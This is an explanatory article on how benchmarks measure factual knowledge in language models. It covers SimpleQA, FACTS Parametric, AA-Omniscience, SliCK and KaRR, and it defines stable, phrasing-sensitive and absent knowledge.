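# How benchmarks separate stable, phrasing-sensitive and absent knowledge in language models

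## Why a wrong answer does not show what a model lacks

A language model's factual knowledge is the information about the world, such as capitals and birth dates, that it can produce without looking anything up. Researchers measure this knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly. This share is a fair summary of how often the model is right but a poorer guide to what it has stored, because a model can miss a question for several reasons other than lacking the fact.

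### How a model holds a fact and produces an answer

A language model consists of parameters, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. If that text often mentions that Paris is the capital of France, the model becomes more likely to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The fact exists in the model as that tendency, not as an entry in a table. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

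A closed-book question tests the parameters alone, since the model receives no documents or search tool. The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Temperature controls the randomness, with 0 equivalent to greedy decoding and 1 using the model's probabilities unchanged. Many recent models also generate intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer.

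A model can give a wrong answer while rating the right one almost as likely, and neither "knows" nor "does not know" describes that state well. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT-large, a 2018 Google model, on a sentence about the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, with the correct city, Florence, blanked out. The model gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or about 17% each, and put Naples just behind. Rome ranked first, so greedy decoding would return it every time, while sampling would return Florence about one time in six.

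Benchmarks now usually use another language model to grade the answer. This grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a label such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Exact text matching would reject valid answers, since "Florence", "Firenze" and "Florence, in Tuscany" should all pass.

### One question per fact

The Conti sentence comes from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test that Petroni and colleagues built to find out how far language models could stand in for databases. They started mostly from facts written as triples, such as Dante, born-in, Florence. They wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation in their main sets, and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On the largest set, about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, BERT-large averaged 32.3%, and the right word was among its top ten in around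 60% of cases. Petroni and colleagues knew that the template mattered, because they had found better and worse ones for some relations, and they argued that their scores gave only a "lower bound" on what the models knew.

Later benchmarks replaced the blanked-out sentences with ordinary questions about harder facts, but mostly still tested each fact with a single wording. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and a second answered it independently. A question was kept only if their answers agreed and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. The best model in the 2024 results, o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly.

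FACTS Parametric followed in December 2025 as part of a suite that Google published in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,104 closed-book questions on topics that interested many users, some worded like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"). Wikipedia contains every answer. To keep the test hard, the team put the candidate questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept only those that all five got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with 76.4%. By March 2026, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had reached 78.93%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

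That selection rule keeps whatever five models got wrong, which includes both facts they never stored and facts they stored but failed to produce for that wording. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because nearly all developers are thought to train on it, so these facts were probably in the models' training data. Models don't necessarily retain every fact they are trained on, but this probable exposure makes missing knowledge a less obvious explanation for the wrong answers than the score suggests.

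As of late 2026, the fullest published results are on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers law, health, software and other professional fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, when GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67% on the older version of the benchmark. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowered most models' scores. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79%.

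The best model still misses about one question in five, and the test's design doesn't show why. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets each of the 3,000 questions once. Models that use thinking generally run at a temperature of 0.6, so that one answer is a random draw. Jackson and colleagues defend the single pass because the overall index hardly moved when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. This is a good defence of the total score, but the total can stay the same while individual answers change between right and wrong, as long as the changes cancel out.

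### The Boardwalk question

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a club in Manchester: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The correct answer is Oasis. If a model replies "The Stone Roses", the benchmark records an error, but at least four different situations could have produced it.

The model's parameters may hold nothing that connects Oasis with the Boardwalk, perhaps because the training text mentioned the gig too rarely or not at all, or because the model was too small to retain it. "The Stone Roses" is then a guess, and a plausible one, since they are also a Manchester band. Plausible wrong answers have been common since LAMA, where BERT-large generally produced a word of the right type even when the word was wrong.

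A model may also have learned a fact but fail to recall it when the question is worded a certain way. For example, it may correctly state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, yet fail when the question names the club and asks for the band. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse. The text around a question can have a similar effect. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked alone and as part of a longer request, and found systematic mismatches between the answers. In the paper's example, a model gives Einstein's date of birth when asked directly but fails to give the same date when writing about his life. A benchmark built only on the longer requests would count that date as something the model lacks.

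Random sampling could also explain the reply. If the model gives the correct answer, "Oasis", a probability of 70%, a single sample will be wrong 30% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but if "The Stone Roses" were ahead by 45% to 40%, the model would give that answer on every run, and the output would not show that "Oasis" was almost as likely. Sampling the same question repeatedly recovers some of this information. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and looked at the most frequent answer. For every model they tested, the more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be right.

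Finally, the fault may lie in the grading. The grader might have misread a reply that names Oasis and then adds a few sentences on the history of the club. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up edition of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They had the original grader mark each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose marks varied most. These often included correct answers with extra information and near misses on numbers, such as a reply that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 (on a measure that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions), although the model itself had not changed.

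The reference answer or the question can also be at fault. The Boardwalk question, for example, depends on the word "famous" to rule out any number of obscure bands that may have made their debut there. To measure this problem in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions with sources at hand. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were grader mistakes, 28 exposed defects in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradict each other, and 13 were mistakes by the person answering. The grader mistakes and data defects, which together affected about 4% of the questions, mattered little when the best model missed more than half of the benchmark. For a model that misses one question in five, the same rate would account for roughly a fifth of the misses, so cleaning the data has become more important as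 scores have risen.

A model may also decline to answer. Accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and models differ widely in how often they decline. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the cleaned-up benchmark. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began to append a short instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Some of the new guesses will be wrong, so the drop does not show how many of those facts the models knew. It does show that a model may decline because of its instructions or its trained caution, and not only because it lacks the fact.

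### Why the cause matters

A missing fact and a stored fact that the model fails to recall need different remedies. If the fact is missing, no rephrasing will bring it out, and the developer needs broader training data or a larger model. Calderon and colleagues make this distinction, and for stored facts they recommend post-training, which can improve how a model uses what it already holds. Thinking can also help with stored facts because it gives the model room to work towards the answer. People who use a finished model cannot retrain it, but they can supply a missing fact through retrieval, which means fetching a document that contains the answer and placing it in the prompt. If the model already holds the fact, a better prompt may be enough, and it costs less than retrieval.

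A developer who misjudges why a model answered wrongly may choose the wrong fix. They may pay for more data on facts the model already has if they treat every wrong answer as a gap in knowledge, or reword questions for weeks about things the model never learned if they treat every one as a prompting problem. The rewording may also leave them with a model that guesses more fluently. Progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate on FACTS Parametric fell by 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but accuracy alone cannot show how much of that improvement came from storing more facts and how much from producing stored facts more dependably.

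Researchers have therefore begun to ask a model several questions about each fact and to sort the facts by the pattern of answers. If a model answers Oasis however the question about that first gig is worded, its knowledge of the fact is stable. If it answers Oasis for some wordings and another band for others, the knowledge is phrasing-sensitive. If no wording produces the right answer, the knowledge is absent. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines the three categories and calls them prompt-agnostic known, prompt-sensitive known and model-specific unknown knowledge. WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, applies a related division using ten questions for every fact.

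A correct answer to a single question is ambiguous too. A model that names Oasis once may do so across many phrasings of the question, or only for the one it was given.

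## Stable, phrasing-sensitive and absent knowledge: the definitions

A benchmark that sorts facts by the pattern of a model's answers needs one rule for when the model passes on a single wording and another for combining the results across wordings. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stated both rules formally in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They objected to tests that ask about each fact once or a few times, because people can express the same fact in almost unlimited ways.

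### Every wording, some wording, no wording

Take the fact that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. Yin and colleagues attach two sets to a fact like this. The set Q contains every question that asks for it, such as "Where was Conti born?" and "Which city was Conti's birthplace?". The set A contains every accepted answer, such as "Florence" and "Firenze". P(a | q) is the probability that the model replies to question q with answer a, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. A threshold, written ε, sets how high this probability must be. It lies above 0.5 and can go up to 1. The definitions are then:

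- Prompt-agnostic (stable) knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
- Unanswerable (absent) knowledge: P(a | q) < ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
- Prompt-sensitive (phrasing-sensitive) knowledge: every fact that meets neither condition.

The model's "knowledge boundary" takes in both stable and phrasing-sensitive facts, so a single successful wording is enough to put a fact inside it.

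A threshold above one half guarantees that greedy decoding will produce the answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is never larger than any one of them. If the whole answer has a probability above 0.5, each token does too, and is therefore the most likely token at its step. Greedy decoding can also produce answers that fall below the threshold, such as a one-token answer with a probability of 0.45 when the next most likely token has 0.40. A benchmark that grades one greedy reply per wording therefore applies a looser test than the formal definition.

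The inequalities are strict, so no fact can be stable at a threshold of 1, because no probability exceeds 1. If a fact's probability under any wording equals the threshold, the fact is phrasing-sensitive, whatever its probabilities under the other wordings. These cases hardly matter in practice, but they show that the phrasing-sensitive class contains every fact that is neither stable nor absent, and that a fact can fall into it for reasons unrelated to phrasing.

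### When a question has several correct answers

The most common such reason is that a fact has more than one accepted answer. Read literally, the definition of stable knowledge requires "Florence" and "Firenze" each to have a probability above one half on the same question, which is impossible because the probabilities of different replies add up to at most 1. Suppose a model replies "Florence" 90% of the time and "Firenze" 8% of the time, however the question is worded. It is right 98% of the time, but the fact counts as phrasing-sensitive because one accepted answer passes the threshold and the other fails. If the model instead gives each answer 49% of the time, both fail on every wording and the fact counts as unanswerable.

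This argument depends on the replies being mutually exclusive. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition that no answer may be the beginning of another. "Florence" is the beginning of "Florence, Italy", so a model that nearly always writes the longer form assigns a high probability to both. Counting the token that ends the reply as part of each answer makes the answers mutually exclusive again.

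The repair is to add up the probabilities of all the accepted answers and compare the total with the threshold:

P(A | q) = the sum of P(a | q) over every a in A.

Both models in the Florence example then score 0.98 on every wording, so the fact is stable. Wiegreffe and colleagues use this sum for multiple-choice questions, following up a problem named in earlier work. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains that "computer" and "PC" share a limited amount of probability, so a correct idea with several names can lose to a wrong one. Computing the sum requires a complete list of the names, which researchers rarely have. They can instead estimate it by sampling 100 replies and having a grader judge each by its meaning. The share marked correct estimates the sum.

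In their experiments, Yin and colleagues relaxed the literal definition and counted a fact as inside the boundary if the model could generate any one of the accepted answers. Their automatic search for better wordings targeted the most likely of these answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) takes a similar approach to multiple-choice tests and scores each option by its most probable wording. Under this approach, not every name has to pass, but the model that splits its replies 49% to 49% would still fall below a threshold above one half.

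Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use no threshold. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, a model might give the correct answers "Florence" and "Firenze" 40% and 5%, and the wrong answers "Rome" and "Naples" 30% and 2%. "Florence" beats both wrong answers and "Firenze" beats only "Naples", so the score is three out of four. The score for the fact is the average over all wordings, and it reaches 1 only if every pair is in the right order for every wording. This measure works well when a model splits its probability evenly between two correct names, but it penalises a model for rating a rare but valid name below a common wrong answer. It also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had enough compute for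 only one wording per fact.

### All possible wordings and the ones a benchmark tries

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* starts from the same three classes and separates all the possible wordings of a fact from the smaller set that a benchmark tries. It also attaches an answer to each question, which avoids testing every accepted answer against every question. It then draws three boundaries, one inside another. The outward boundary encloses the facts that a model gets right on every tested wording. The parametric boundary encloses everything stored in the parameters, which means every fact that at least one possible wording would bring out. The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as a question and answer. Together these give four kinds of knowledge:

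| Name in the survey | Condition | Wordings that the condition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Every wording passes | Tested |
| Prompt-sensitive known | At least one wording passes, and at least one tested wording fails | All possible for the pass, tested for the failure |
| Model-specific unknown | No wording passes | All possible |
| Model-agnostic unknown | No wording exists, because no human has the knowledge | None |

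The formula for the fourth kind mistakenly selects these facts from a collection that the survey has defined as known to humans, which cannot contain them. It also gives them an empty set of wordings. Any statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so such a fact meets the formal conditions for both stable and absent knowledge. The survey's text keeps these facts out of absent knowledge by adding that a model-specific unknown must have at least one wording. Applying the same condition to stable knowledge would keep them out of that category too.

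In practice, the two taxonomies can classify the same fact differently. If a model passes on all five tested wordings but would fail on an untested sixth, the fact is prompt-agnostic in the survey and prompt-sensitive for Yin and colleagues. The survey describes its tested class as an approximation to the "truly" prompt-agnostic one. A benchmark can measure only the survey's version, but under that version, whether a fact counts as stable depends on which wordings are tested.

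In the stricter sense, which covers all possible wordings, a finite test cannot prove that knowledge is stable or absent, because an untested wording could give a different result. It can only establish that knowledge is phrasing-sensitive. A single failure rules out stable knowledge and a single pass rules out absent knowledge, so one of each is enough, assuming that the grading is right and the pass was not a lucky guess.

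Published results therefore set limits on how many facts belong in each category. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase benchmark questions, removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models on the rest with sampling switched off. On about 1,040 SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording. It answered 25.0% correctly in every wording and 49.2% in at least one, so 24.2% of the facts had mixed results and 50.8% had no correct answer. Further wordings could only move facts into the mixed group, so at most 25.0% of these facts are stable in the strict sense, at most 50.8% are absent, and at least 24.2% are phrasing-sensitive. Faghih and colleagues also describe their measurements of instability as lower bounds.

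These limits depend on treating one correct answer as evidence that the model has the fact. Faghih and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a random guess at the capital of France would have to pick the right city from thousands. The defence is weaker when there are few candidates. If a question has ten plausible answers and a model guesses afresh on each of eight wordings, it will be right at least once 57% of the time. Grading a single reply per wording would not catch this, but a probability threshold of one half would, because each guess has only a 10% chance of being right.

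### How thresholds and added wordings move facts between classes

The table below gives invented probabilities for three facts. Each number is the total probability of all accepted answers to one wording. The sixth wording becomes relevant later.

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
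| Conti was born in Florence | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Michio Sugeno received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

With the first five wordings and a threshold of 0.6, each class contains one fact. The Oasis fact passes on all five wordings, the Conti fact passes on wordings 1 and 3, and the Sugeno fact never passes. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the Oasis fact phrasing-sensitive, because wording 5 now fails, and makes the Conti fact absent. If the threshold stays at 0.6 and the sixth wording is added, all three facts are phrasing-sensitive.

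| Fact | Five wordings, threshold 0.6 | Five wordings, threshold 0.8 | Six wordings, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | Stable | Phrasing-sensitive | Phrasing-sensitive |
| Conti | Phrasing-sensitive | Absent | Phrasing-sensitive |
| Sugeno | Absent | Absent | Phrasing-sensitive |

A fact's class depends on the lowest and highest probability the model gives it across the tested wordings. The fact is stable if the lowest is above a set threshold, absent if the highest is below it, and phrasing-sensitive otherwise. Raising the threshold can therefore move a fact from stable to phrasing-sensitive or absent, or from phrasing-sensitive to absent, but not in the other direction. Adding wordings can only lower the lowest probability or raise the highest, so the stable and absent classes can lose facts to the phrasing-sensitive class but can't gain any.

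The number of wordings tested can greatly affect how a fact is classified, even when failures are rare. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing on any one wording of a fact, and the results for different wordings are independent. Its chance of passing on all n wordings is 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for 4 wordings, 54% for 12 and 36% for 20. Likewise, a fact that the model has only a 5% chance of producing on each wording will look absent 81% of the time with 4 wordings and 36% with 20.

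A model that handles one phrasing will usually handle a similar one, so real wordings are not independent and the decline is slower in practice. If every wording gave the same result, there would be no decline. The rate of decline depends on how many wordings there are and how much they differ.

Existing question sets differ in both respects. Yin and colleagues used two collections of sentence templates: KAssess, which averages 5.82 templates per relation, and ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations, or about 8.6 each. If the results for different wordings are independent, a fact with a 95% pass rate would pass all six of six wordings 74% of the time and all nine of nine 63% of the time. If 74% of a model's facts are stable on one benchmark and 63% on another, the gap may therefore come entirely from the number of wordings. The sizes of the stable and absent classes can be compared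 between models only if the models were tested with the same wordings and the same threshold.

Measures that don't depend on the best or worst wording avoid this drift. Faghih and colleagues also counted how often the result for the original question differed from the most common result across its paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they repeated the count using three ways of filtering the paraphrases, which kept an average of 8.44, 4.37 and 7.30 per problem. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 3.09%, 2.67% and 1.98%, and did not rise steadily with the number of paraphrases. Such a measure is easier to compare across benchmarks, but it cannot identify facts that a model produces under only one unusual wording.

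### Consistent errors and scattered guesses

Absent knowledge, as defined so far, covers two different kinds of failure. One model might answer "The Stone Roses" to every question about the Boardwalk gig, while another might name a different Manchester band each time. Both are always wrong, but only the first behaves as if it had learned something false.

*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases with a taxonomy of five statuses. It samples 100 replies across 20 paraphrases of a question, groups the replies by meaning and uses statistical tests to find the most common answer or answers. If one answer is clearly the most common, the knowledge is consistent, and either correct or wrong. If several answers are statistically tied for most common and others are less common, the knowledge is conflicting. It counts as correct if the right answer is among those tied, and wrong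 otherwise. The knowledge is absent if the tests cannot distinguish the replies from uniform guessing, or if most replies are refusals or otherwise invalid. The Stone Roses model would be consistently wrong, and the model that scatters its guesses would have absent knowledge.

"Absent" therefore means something different here than it does for Yin and colleagues, so counts of absent facts from the two schemes are not interchangeable. The statistical tests also classify a fact as absent by default. With few samples, they may not distinguish a weak preference for one answer from uniform guessing, so tests with fewer samples will tend to classify more facts as absent.

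Pooling replies also hides how much a model's accuracy depends on wording. A model that is right 70% of the time on each of 20 wordings has the same pooled total as one that is always right on 14 and always wrong on 6. Xiao and colleagues would give both the same status, although only the second model's accuracy depends on phrasing.

### What it would mean for a model to know a fact

None of these schemes defines knowledge itself, as the survey acknowledges. It refers to *Defining Knowledge*, in which Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) work out what five philosophical accounts of knowledge would each require of a language model. They also ask whether a model should have to get every paraphrase of a fact right to count as knowing it. LAMA and the many studies modelled on it require only one successful sentence.

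The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model that knows a statement rates it well above the alternatives, accepts what follows from it and accepts nothing that contradicts it. Under a more lenient account based on J. L. Austin, the related beliefs have to be relevant but only have to be right most of the time. Robert Nozick's account adds the need for a justification, which for a model could be sound reasoning or a source in its training data. Linda Zagzebski's account requires the belief to come from an effort to reach the truth. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as too basic to analyse into parts. Fierro and colleagues advise against building a test on his view because, in its simplest form, it would mean that a model knows whatever it says.

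Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on which account of knowledge is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's small 2024 model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. On Sartwell's account, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply that they are not. On Austin's account, it does know, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. It also knows on Nozick's account, because it produced an acceptable explanation when prompted to reason step by step.

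Paraphrasing "Are platypuses mammals?" would not have exposed the contradiction, because no paraphrase of the question mentions eggs. Stable knowledge therefore requires less than knowledge in Sartwell's sense. A model with stable knowledge gives the same correct answer across wordings, but it may not be able to use the fact or accept what follows from it.

Researchers do not agree on which account of knowledge to use. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 volunteers, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. These percentages are rough because the groups were small and the models were those of 2024. Most respondents in both groups agreed with Zagzebski's account (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists),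 but how to test it on a model is still an open question.

Her account does point to a weakness in all tests that rely on rewording a question. Oasis are among the most famous bands to come out of Manchester, and a model might name them in reply to any question about a Manchester band's first gig. It would then answer every wording of the Boardwalk question correctly, and the fact would count as stable, even if nothing in the model's parameters connected Oasis with the club. Fierro and colleagues describe a partial remedy from earlier research, which is to discard facts that a model can still predict when a crucial part of the question is missing. If the model still answers Oasis when the club's name is left out, its correct answers to the full question are poor evidence that it has learned anything about the Boardwalk.

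## Knowledge by degree: chance in sampling and differences between prompts

Even when the wording of a question stays the same, sampling and the text before the question can change a model's answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) accounted for both with SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method that sorts facts by how dependably a model produces them. They were studying fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, and needed to know which facts in those examples were new to the model.

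### How SliCK sorts facts

The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a Google family from 2023. Gekhman and colleagues used the base version, which has had no post-training as an assistant and needs examples to show it what form an answer should take. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata facts into questions using one template per relation. Every question about an occupation, for instance, reads "What kind of work does X do?" The procedure for each fact has four steps:

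1. Put four solved examples of the same relation before the question, such as Nicolas Roeg, film director. Do this with ten random sets of examples, which gives ten prompts that all end in the same question.
2. Record the model's greedy answer to each prompt, ten in all.
3. Sample 16 more answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, 160 in all.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer, and count the correct greedy answers and the correct sampled answers separately.

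| Class | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

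The counts that the paper lists by relation give slightly different shares for the training questions: 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%.

SliCK varies the examples that precede a question and the random sampling of answers, but never the wording of the question itself. Its classes therefore don't measure stable, phrasing-sensitive and absent knowledge, although they resemble finer versions of those categories. If the question were reworded as "What is X's job?", a model might get a HighlyKnown fact wrong or an Unknown fact right. A MaybeKnown fact is sensitive to the prompt, but SliCK doesn't test whether it is sensitive to phrasing.

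The grading also places some facts too low on the scale, because SliCK accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were more or less specific than the reference.

### Checking the classes by fine-tuning

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the classes predicted a result that wasn't used to define them. They fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts and asked it about others. No subject or answer appeared in both sets, so the training could teach the model how to answer but not the answers to the test questions. If the classes reflect what the model knows, the fine-tuned model should still get HighlyKnown facts right and Unknown facts wrong.

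They ran the test with five training sets, one for each class and one with the natural mixture. They measured accuracy when the model did best on a separate set of questions, and again after 50 passes through the training set, by which time the model had memorised it.

| Class of the tested facts | Accuracy at the best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.0–98.7% | 55.8–98.4% |
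| MaybeKnown | 52.9–69.9% | 36.6–68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5–14.1% | 8.5–17.2% |
| Unknown | 0.4–1.8% | 0.7–3.2% |

Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was at least 95% in eight of the ten settings. It was lower after 50 passes on WeaklyKnown facts alone (73.5%) or Unknown facts alone (55.8%), more because the training did damage than because the facts were sorted badly. Using ten prompts also sorted facts better than using fewer. With fewer, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown facts correctly, so the smaller test had missed facts the model held.

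SliCK also identified unknown facts better than a method that uses less computation, which shows the model the correct answer and asks whether it is true. When both methods labelled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model got far more of the other method's "unknown" facts right than of SliCK's.

This is good evidence that the classes reflect a real difference in how easily one model produces a fact. It is weaker evidence about whether a fact is absent from the model, because the fine-tuned model was tested on the same question templates as before, and a model may encode a fact that never appears in its answers.

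### Which facts fine-tuning makes a model lose

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) applied the SliCK classes to three open-weight models from 2024, testing each question with 20 prompts that each contained three random examples. They classed 46.6% of facts as HighlyKnown, 32.4% as MaybeKnown, 5.3% as WeaklyKnown and 15.8% as Unknown. The HighlyKnown share is nearly twice that of PaLM 2-S, but Kaplan and colleagues kept only four relations, such as capitals and the languages of written works, and required more than 30% of the facts in each to be HighlyKnown. The shares therefore depend on the choice of facts as much as on the model.

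Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and tested them on facts left out of the training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown facts, to 80%, and by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, from 64% to 43%. The two larger models lost 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown facts and 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. When they left the Unknown facts out of the training, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts stayed near 60%, so learning new facts caused most of the loss.

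Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by how far the right answer leads the next most likely one. Learning new facts disturbs the stored ones, and when the lead is small, a small disturbance is enough to put a wrong answer ahead. The disturbance was greatest when new and old names resembled each other. Teaching the model the countries of a million invented places with names like "Bergadena" lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while teaching it a million random codes lowered it by at most 4. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell about 15 points from its peak during training, but only about 2 with a training method that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

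Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts did not fit the pattern. It started at about 15–17% and barely changed when the training data included new facts, but fell to 4–5% when the data contained only HighlyKnown facts. The four classes therefore do not simply rank facts by how easily they are lost. Kaplan and colleagues also note that fine-tuning may damage a model's recall of a fact without erasing the fact itself.

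A fact can change class for reasons unrelated to whether the model stores it. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, sorted 21,036 facts by how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew them. They classed 13% as HighlyKnown, 19% as MaybeKnown and 68% as Unknown, and had no WeaklyKnown class. After they fine-tuned the model on ten new facts, 409 facts dropped from HighlyKnown to Unknown and 111 moved the other way, although at least 101 of those 111 were not in the training data. In about a fifth of the upward moves, the original model had declined to answer and the fine-tuned model no longer did.

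### Measuring how much the question raises the answer's probability

SliCK gives full credit for a correct answer even if the model would have given it to almost any similar question, as it might with Oasis and any Manchester club. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, address this by measuring how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt specifies the fact. Their score, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), treats a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as the Boardwalk, "hosted the first gig of" and Oasis:

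- KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)
- KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)
- KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

P(o | s, r) is the probability of Oasis when the prompt names the club, the Boardwalk, and gives the relation, a first gig. P(o | s) is the average probability of Oasis when the club is fixed and the relation varies, and P(o | r) is the average when the relation is fixed and the club varies. Each figure is the total probability of all the listed names for the answer, averaged over many wordings, with more weight on wordings to which the model assigns higher probability.

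Suppose a model gives Oasis a probability of 0.40 on the full question, 0.02 when the relation varies and 0.30 when the club varies. The two ratios are 20 and 1.3, so KaRR is about 5. If a second model gave the same probabilities except for 0.005 when the club varies, its second ratio would be 80 and its KaRR would be 40. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known above 22, so only the second model would count as knowing this one, although both are equally likely to answer the full question correctly.

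They chose 22 because at that value the share of facts known by GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, matched human judgements on a sample of 200. Their data, the KAssess collection that Yin and colleagues drew on, has 3,488 sentence templates for 600 relations and about 1.4 million alternative names for people, places and things. On 10,691 of its facts, the share known by 20 models ranged from 3% for T5-large to 23% for OPT-175B. These models are old, so the method is now more relevant than the results.

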